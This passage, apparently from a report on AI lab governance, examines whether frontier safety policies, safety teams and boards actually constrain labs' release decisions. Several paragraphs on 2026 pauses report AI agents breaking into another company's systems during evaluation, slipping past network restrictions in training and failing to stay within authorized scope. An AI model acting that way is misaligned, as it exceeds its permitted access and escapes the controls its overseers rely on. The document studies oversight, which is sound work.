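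Whether a company follows through also depends on whom the rule inconveniences. An incentive plan puts the chief executive's pay at risk, and a buyback takes away cash they could otherwise spend. Companies were less likely to follow through on either when the chief executive dominated the board. At a lab, a rule that can delay a launch mainly inconveniences the executives who want to launch. The person responsible for the rule may be able to do little if those executives also control that person's budget and promotion.

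The organizations in all of these studies chose which structures to adopt, so those that chose effective ones may have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured. A lab that copied the design of the diversity committees without sharing the motives of the employers that created them might get a worse result.

### How far this carries over to labs

King and Lenox had about 1,500 firms to compare. AI labs have published only a dozen safety policies, too few for a statistical test to separate the effect of a committee from the other differences between labs such as OpenAI and Naver. The small number could help enforcement, since Rees's nuclear operators were also few and could watch one another closely. But regulation had reduced competition among those operators, while labs compete intensely.

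Outcomes are a more serious problem, because shares, pounds of chemicals and managers can all be counted, but the worst harms that labs' policies are meant to prevent have not occurred. Even in the chemical industry, accidents were too rare to reveal much about a particular firm, so King and Lenox used routine emissions to measure performance instead. The equivalent at a lab would be something that can be recorded for every model, such as whether the lab finished its tests before release or fixed the problems they revealed. Such records could expose policy–practice decoupling. They would reveal much less about means–ends decoupling, just as low routine emissions at a chemical plant don't rule out a faulty valve.

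The researchers also depended on compulsory reports, which the government collected for years from every firm in the same form. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI labs publish their own accounts in their own formats, and have done so for only a few years.

Labs may also have more self-interest in taking their rules seriously than chemical companies did. King and Lenox observe that overfishing hurts fishermen directly, while pollution hurt chemical companies mostly through their reputation, which a trade association could also try to repair with publicity. Labs are closer to the fishermen, because a catastrophe caused by AI could kill the people who built it. However, the catastrophe is uncertain and each lab might expect a rival to cause it anyway, while a lab that waits would lose sales immediately.

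For these reasons, the finding that 52 percent of incentive plans went unused should not be read as an estimate of how many labs ignore their safety policies. The pay studies are more useful as evidence of how audiences respond to formal plans. Professional investors, with money at stake and the relevant document in front of them, still rewarded companies for plans they never used.

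## Safety policies compared with what the labs did

People who compare labs' promises with their conduct depend mostly on what the labs choose to publish, so they often can't tell whether a lab broke a promise or kept it without saying so. They have no equivalent of the compulsory reports that exposed unused pay plans and slow progress on emissions.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen companies on how well they had shown that they kept these commitments.

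The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company stored the weights securely, whether it limited access to staff who needed it, and whether it had a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if it had itself published the evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and news reports did not count.

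The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, apparently because they scored Palantir at zero in one count and at 100 percent in the other. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Some of them hardly develop their own models, and describing defenses in detail may help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators, so a company can evidently disclose something about its defenses without revealing too much.

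The results on information sharing show that a structure can be more common than the practice it is meant to support. All sixteen companies belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a forum on AI safety, but only seven belonged to a forum in which, as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, members told one another about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly, and an agreement does not by itself show that the tests took place.

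Some companies claimed more than Wang and colleagues credited. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards program for finding security flaws but did not say the program covered its AI systems.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership helped a company earn one of the 30 points, but that indicator explains only about 3 percentage points of the gap. The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, and these may have helped its members score higher. However, its members include some of the richest companies in the industry, and all six signed in the first round. Inflection, the only first-round signatory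 outside the Forum, scored 37 percent, so signing early was apparently not enough for a high score.

These scores can't show that the commitments changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they had no models that produced either. A low score could mean decoupling, slow implementation or a company not disclosing what it did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

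### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute used a wider range of evidence for the July 2026 edition of its index, including news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine labs answered. Seven outside experts graded the labs on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's pauses that summer.

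Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Two of the six areas are particularly relevant to coupling: the safety policy a lab has published and the risk assessments it has carried out on its current models.

| Lab | Published safety policy | Risk assessments carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
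| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Labs with better policies also scored better on assessing risk. The policies may have governed the testing, or careful labs may have done both well. The experts may also have let their opinion of a lab's policy affect their grade for its testing.

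The institute's specific findings are more informative than the grades. None of the nine labs had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm. The experts found no procedure at xAI that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". Tests that end that late can still stop a public release, but they can't protect anyone from what the model does inside the company before then. If the aim is to catch dangers before people start relying on a model, this timing is a fairly clear case of means–ends decoupling.

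The institute cannot check the labs' official reports, so it assumes they are truthful. It is also not neutral, since it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes this history and adds that several of the institute's graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This objection serves Mistral's interests, but it is reasonable for indicators based on the assumption that a lab controls how people use its model.

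### Three disputed releases

Scores across many companies reveal little about what happened when a rule got in the way of a particular release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three such cases. They come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for violations of labs' safety policies, so they can't show how often labs keep their rules.

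xAI was late with its policy. In February 2025 it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version followed in August, six months after its own deadline. This looks more like slow implementation than decoupling, since the policy did eventually appear.

In the August version of its safety policy, xAI committed not to release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for writing code. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model can act on its own, as coding models often do.

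If the rule covered coding models, xAI behaved like the hypothetical Lab B, which tested its model, found it above the threshold and released it anyway. An exemption is more convincing when a lab states it before seeing the score. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. The rule may have led xAI to make its models more honest, or xAI may have trained this one just enough to pass.

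Google's case is less clear. In its policy, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said it had also run additional evaluations and found Deep Think safe to release.

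Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. That is plausible but unproven, and it may not matter much, because a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance whichever model produced it. If Google ran the additional evaluations before launching Deep Think, it kept its promise to test but told no one; otherwise, it broke the promise. Either way, users got a more capable product with no new evaluation to read.

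OpenAI's dispute was about what its policy meant. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is activating the associated safeguards, but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the policy's standard.

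In its defense, OpenAI said the policy was ambiguous. It said it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

If the critics are right, OpenAI did not follow its own rule, which is policy–practice decoupling. If OpenAI is right, it made a drafting mistake, but under its interpretation a lab needs safeguards only when a model has an ability the lab can't reliably measure, so the lab will not reliably know when it needs them.

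In all three cases the company interpreted its own rule in a way that permitted the release. This is suggestive, but it does not prove bad faith. When a lab interprets an ambiguous rule strictly and holds a model back, watchdogs have nothing to complain about, so such cases would rarely become public.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in 2025

Anthropic's experience in 2025 is better evidence that a policy can change what a lab does. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was meant for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

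Since October 2024, the policy had also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This requirement replaced a fixed set of tests. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. They include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and tighter security for model weights.

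Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later joined Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models as hard to trick without a policy like it. The screening needed work from many departments. Engineers had to build it into the products and keep it cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests it had blocked. Anthropic also had to get the partners that sell access to its models to apply the same rules. The policy gave these people a common goal, and a named officer met with them regularly to coordinate the work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found something similar in American workplaces, where diversity programs worked better once someone was responsible for the results.

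Karnofsky is fairly critical of the policy's other effects, though he works for Anthropic and would be expected to speak well of it. He is unsure whether the screening was worth so much effort. He also worries that the focus on stopping thieves from copying model weights drew attention away from ordinary security. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop sophisticated employees from stealing the weights, or only outsiders and less capable insiders. Anthropic had issued a new version of the policy on May 14, the same month it activated the safeguards. An outsider would need to compare the old and new versions to rule out a convenient last-minute change like the one made by the invented Lab D.

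No accident seems to have forced Anthropic to adopt the safeguards. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, yet it kept them. Anthropic may have had other motives, such as its reputation for caution, but the most direct explanation for why it acted when the evidence was still unclear is a rule that put the burden of proof on the company.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

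OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed specific incidents. In July, during an evaluation, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on hold until August 28.

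The written policy may have contributed, because it calls for halting development at the Critical level, which OpenAI had already said Astra might reach. But OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the policy, which suggests that its executives did not think the existing rules were enough. Anthropic, whose policy is quite different, also paused some of its riskier training that summer after its own models breached outside organizations during tests. It described this pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the two labs had different rules but responded similarly to similar incidents, the incidents are a more likely cause than the policies.

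OpenAI paused a second time in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an agent that got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both accounts describe the pause as a reaction to something OpenAI's models had already done.

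The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence of coupling. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters says that OpenAI dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Testing found a problem before release and OpenAI gave up a planned product, which is how a frontier safety policy is supposed to work.

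It is unclear whether the policy caused OpenAI to shelve the model. If OpenAI rated the model High or Critical, the policy would have forbidden releasing it without sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI had interpreted its rule on misalignment narrowly in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The most obvious change by September was that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and escaped their restrictions in training, although OpenAI was also rewriting the policy. Those incidents might have led even a lab with no written policy to shelve the model.

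OpenAI needed people who could test the model and executives who would listen to them, and the policy may still have helped to provide both. But if a lab applies its rules strictly only after an incident, the rules will do little to prevent the first one.

### Weakened pledges to pause

Pausing development is probably the most expensive thing a safety policy can require. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. They judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pledge. OpenAI's policy now allows it to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. The reviewers warned that labs could end up in a race to the bottom if they excuse themselves whenever a competitor is careless.

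Anthropic made the best-documented change. Its October 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other labs did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

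Anthropic feared that if a careful lab paused alone, careless ones would take the lead. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new version sets out three scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and will delay as needed. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own work until it does. In the third, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay its work.

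For now, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. Labs reveal so little about their models and safeguards that the first two scenarios may seldom clearly apply, in which case the policy would rarely require a delay.

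In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals. It describes the goals as targets against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower them only because it can't reach them. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic did this work, but the two goals required activities rather than results, and a lab can launch a security project without becoming more secure.

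Version 3.0 was an open revision rather than decoupling, and some of its changes placed new demands on the company. For instance, if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other labs being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now also approve the risk report. However, version 3.0 loosened the promise that would have burdened Anthropic most. The October 2024 revision was mixed too, doubling the time allowed between comprehensive tests from three months to six but adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

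Anthropic also keeps many of its detailed promises out of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses to comply with California law. Gallagher points out that the framework is much less detailed than Anthropic's voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic says it wants the voluntary policy to concentrate on the most severe risks and not to cover every legal duty. That is a sensible reason for having two documents, but it doesn't explain why the one with legal force is vaguer.

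The labs still accept pausing in principle. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But they wanted other well-resourced labs, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first or specified what would trigger or end a pause.

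### Whether profit pressure empties the policies

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher).

Hermle and Leicht argue that even a lab whose founders care mainly about safety has to act as if it were maximizing profit. They reason that a lab must have leading models to attract researchers and investment, and only large technology companies and investors can pay for the computing power those models need. These backers want a return, so they are unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a model that the lab might withhold for reasons beyond its own legal liability, and they can take their money to a less scrupulous competitor. Nobody outside the lab can enforce a voluntary safety policy, so it lasts only as long as the lab's executives want it to. Hermle and Leicht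 noted that Meta had no such policy at the time and did not seem to have suffered for it.

They did not think that profit and safety always conflict. Customers like reliable models, and some safety research also improves products. The two conflict when a rule would cost the lab more than it gains from being safe or looking safe.

Karnofsky favored making commitments early and revising them as labs learned more. He worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023, and thought a policy could be useful without being unbreakable, because a lab that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of lacking it, and legislators can require safeguards that labs have already tried. He says that getting one careful lab to pause on its own was never a central aim. METR's early description of these policies suggested an exception for when less careful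 labs were pressing ahead. But he accepts that many people understood Anthropic's policy as a firmer promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argues that the old pledge had begun to distort Anthropic's judgment. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The safeguards would then have to withstand attacks by governments, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time without pausing, potentially for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the same incentive and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

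Karnofsky does not think Anthropic's decisions under this pressure were unreasonable. Still, if failing a test would stop a company's main business for years, its staff have a reason to choose an easier test or interpret the result generously. A strict rule could then lead to means–ends decoupling, with a test that no longer detects the danger. Removing the pledge reduces this temptation, but it also weakens the consequences when a test does reveal a danger.

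Hermle and Leicht were largely right about what would happen. Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise before it had to keep it, and gave competition as a large part of the reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky may also be right that a pause by one lab would make nobody safer. Outsiders can't tell from the revision whether Anthropic made it for that reason, to protect its business, or both.

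The ASL-3 safeguards fit the prediction less well. They were inconvenient, taking a great deal of staff time and annoying some customers, yet version 3.0 commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving them. It seems that a lab will keep a rule that requires some money and effort, but not one that could threaten its place among the leading labs. This conclusion is tentative because it rests mostly on one company and the word of one of its employees.

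The two sides also disagree about how voluntary policies affect the law. Karnofsky hoped that governments would treat the labs' own practices as a minimum. Hermle and Leicht feared that laws built on the labs' documents would contain mainly what suited the labs. Both views have some truth. California and New York have passed laws that require labs to publish a safety policy and follow it, which might not have happened if the labs had never written any. But Gallagher observes that these laws do little to stop companies from weakening their policies. A lab that could be fined for breaking its own rule may avoid the penalty by rewriting the rule first.

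## Safety teams and boards, on paper and in decisions

A rule against releasing a dangerous model has no effect unless somebody is in a position to apply it. At a lab, that is usually a safety team, the executives it advises, or the board. Four tests help to show whether such a body could change a decision that the lab's executives would rather not change:

- Resources: does it have the staff, money and computing power its job requires, or must it ask the people it might obstruct?
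- Information: does it learn what a model can do, and when the lab plans to release it, early enough to matter?
- Power to stop a release: can it say no, or can it only advise someone who can?
- Security from dismissal: can its members object without losing their jobs, and can executives dissolve it?

A team that fails all four can still be influential if the chief executive listens to it, but that influence may end when the chief executive loses patience or leaves.

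### Ethics workers at technology companies

Two groups of researchers have used decoupling theory to study people who work on AI ethics, which covers problems such as racial bias in software. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who had done this work at technology companies. Four others worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics and could describe how colleagues saw the ethics workers. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

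Hardly anyone at these companies opposed the ethics workers, and product teams often said they wanted to help. But the ethics workers could not require changes, and product managers controlled the time and money that changes would take. Product teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, when a launch was close and a major change would delay it. Academics had repeatedly criticized one director's part of his company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up.

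The companies also rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down to make it more responsible, and he never saw evidence strong enough to prove it. When ethics workers offered engineers tools for checking how well a model served different groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

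Ethics workers had little formal authority, so they relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganizations disrupted. The intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to be the one telling a team to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if he did.

Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was a likely setting for means–ends decoupling. Much of what they heard sounds more like policy–practice decoupling, because the companies published principles that their product teams could decline to act on.

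Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). They asked separately whether the professionals had established regular procedures and whether those procedures changed products. The professionals had been more successful at establishing procedures than at changing products. Some had added ethics checks to the release process or made documentation a requirement. But one described a team that had its own engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find product teams willing to work with it.

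Ethics workers were most persuasive when they could present a change as regulatory compliance or better product quality. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because it does little about concerns that are neither compliance risks nor product flaws.

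Both studies rely on what ethics workers said about their own influence, and frustrated people may have been more willing to talk. Many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Ahlawat and colleagues borrowed part of their framework from the earlier study, so the agreement between the two is not fully independent.

Neither study is mainly about frontier safety. A lab's safety team has at least one advantage over these ethics workers, because a frontier safety policy can set a threshold in advance, so engineers know what score to reach. But Ahlawat and colleagues found that speculative harms were hard to communicate to product teams, which puts safety teams at a disadvantage because a catastrophe that has never happened is among the most speculative harms.

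### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and every research group at a lab wants more of it.

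Six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to the promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but its leaders routinely refused this team's requests. Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation puts the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

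These figures don't establish that OpenAI broke its promise. It had pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also gave no schedule, and one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get equal amounts each year or most of the compute in the fourth year.

If OpenAI had spread the compute evenly, it would have given the team 5 percent of the July 2023 total each year, and so roughly 4 percent over the ten months the team existed. If the *New Yorker*'s figure refers to the same total, the team received at most about half of that. But if OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it was not yet behind when it dissolved the team. The number made the pledge sound precise, but without a schedule, nobody could show before 2027 that OpenAI had broken it.

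Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* reports that he also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work. OpenAI's announcement had described a research program and given the team no authority over releases, so the team probably could not have stopped one.

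The team's resources seem to have depended heavily on Sutskever. Kahn's sources said that only he had enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he never came back to work after Altman returned. Five sources said the team's compute shortage then got worse, though another said the team had been short from the start.

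Kahn's sources were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. At the time, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticized it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that it was changing its exit paperwork. The agreements make the record harder to interpret, because former employees who said nothing may have had no complaints or may not have wanted to risk their shares.

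### Harmless reasons to reorganize a safety team

OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research organization. Holmes notes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics took the move as further evidence that the company was not serious about safety. But a separate team is easy to ignore, as many of the ethics workers had discovered, and they were more effective when product teams involved them early. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn interpreted their statement as a shift away from theoretical work on future models and toward testing models in development. Technology companies also often reorganize for reasons unrelated to safety.

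There is some evidence that the research continued. The Future of Life Institute, which counts the labs' publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks, found 2 from OpenAI in 2023, 12 in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 5 in the first five months of 2026. Publication counts are a crude measure, and some of the 2024 papers may have come from the Superalignment team itself. OpenAI also told the institute that it has groups working to interpret models' internal workings, oversee and control models, and prevent them from scheming against their developers.

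But OpenAI lost many of the people who had done this work. In August 2024 Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. Later that year OpenAI told members of its AGI Readiness team, which worked on preparing for highly capable AI, that it was dissolving that team too. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), team member Rosie Campbell testified about this in court in 2026. She said members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do.

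A reorganization is probably harmless if the same work continues with similar resources and somebody can still object to a release. Outsiders can follow papers and departures, but they can't see how much compute the work gets or whether anyone listens to objections. So OpenAI's safety research may have recovered while its safety staff lost influence, or integration may have given them more influence.

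### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power than any safety team. It belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman on November 17, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A board fails the test of information if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it, however much legal power it has. Sutskever, then a director, testified in 2026 that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

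OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Sutskever publicly said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Within days Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever and several other directors who had been involved left the board.

This board was almost the opposite of ceremonial, since the directors used their strongest power and lost. They had the legal authority to appoint a new chief executive but could not make employees work for one. Outsiders who read a lab's charter therefore also need to know whether staff and investors would accept a decision they disliked. The episode reveals less about safety, because the board's stated complaint was about candor, not a particular model.

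Campbell testified that she was concerned because the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. An independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's dismissal produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the old board was right. Campbell and Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not establish how much authority OpenAI's safety staff had.

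OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month that the company disbanded the Superalignment team. The committee was meant to oversee the company's safety decisions, but Altman himself was one of its first members and stayed on it until that September. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety and security practices throughout OpenAI.

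On paper, the committee can reverse executives' decisions on safeguards or require a different course. But its members are not at the lab every day, and they probably depend on employees to tell them which decisions to examine closely. The Future of Life Institute describes the committee's powers but gives no example of their use. Executives may avoid decisions they expect the committee to reverse, or the committee may never object.

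The Foundation also has money at stake. Its shares in the business were worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. A delayed release could lower the value of those shares. Directors may well accept that cost, since safety is part of the Foundation's mission, but they are less financially independent than one might expect of a nonprofit's directors.

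The institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting executives override the Safety Advisory Group. This would help only if members of the group could disagree with the chief executive without risking their positions.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to solve the problem of financial interest by giving power over its board to people who own no part of the company. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority, as time passes and the company reaches funding milestones. When a trustee leaves, the remaining trustees choose a replacement in consultation with Anthropic.

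Anthropic's executives can't dismiss a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust they disagree with, but a large enough majority of its stockholders can change the whole arrangement. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic calls the structure experimental and describes the stockholders' power to change it as a failsafe in case it works badly. That power would also let investors remove a Trust that was working well but costing them money, so the trustees' security depends on how large the majority must be and who holds the shares.

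The trustees have much less power over individual releases. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a report on a model's risks. They then send their decision to the board and the Trust. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether the board or the Trust could veto the decision, except when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risks competitors pose and so needs approval from both.

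The Trust also has a smaller power, which is to require outside review of some risk reports without executives' agreement. Anthropic must have an outside expert review the full report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The trustees, the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each decide that too much is missing.

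The Trust's best-known actions so far are its board appointments. It chose Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix, in 2025. These appointments show that the trustees use their main power, but not that they have changed any decision about a model. Appointing directors is a slow way to influence a company that releases a new model every few months. If trustees and executives seriously disagreed, the directors could replace the chief executive, but OpenAI's board had that power too. Staff might be more willing to accept such a decision from directors whom the Trust had appointed over several years, but this hasn't been tested.

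### Who decides at the other labs

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have nothing like the Trust, and their policies vary widely in how clearly they assign decisions. This table summarizes the Future of Life Institute's findings as of June 2026:

| Lab | Who decides on a release | Who outside management can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision |
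| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust must approve in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Nobody named |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | The board oversees compliance, with no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Google DeepMind releases a model only after "the appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable. Without the committee's name, an outsider can't ask whether it has enough staff, what it knows or who appoints its members, though a large company may leave out such names because they change often. The institute could not tell whether any internal body can halt a release without top executives' agreement.

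Meta assigns responsibility more clearly. Its Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments and reports to the Chief AI Officer, who must provide enough staff, money and computing power. Either can ask for more tests or safeguards, but a release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Making one person responsible helped American employers' diversity programs, and it may help here. But the executive who approves releases also supervises the director and controls the director's resources.

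xAI gives individual employees responsibility for particular risks but does not say who decides whether to release a model. It also allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a test has identified. If nobody in particular has to make that judgment, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad one. Like Google and Meta, xAI signed the September 2026 White House accord, which calls for an independent board committee, so all three may eventually have to name one.

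### Whether employees can object safely

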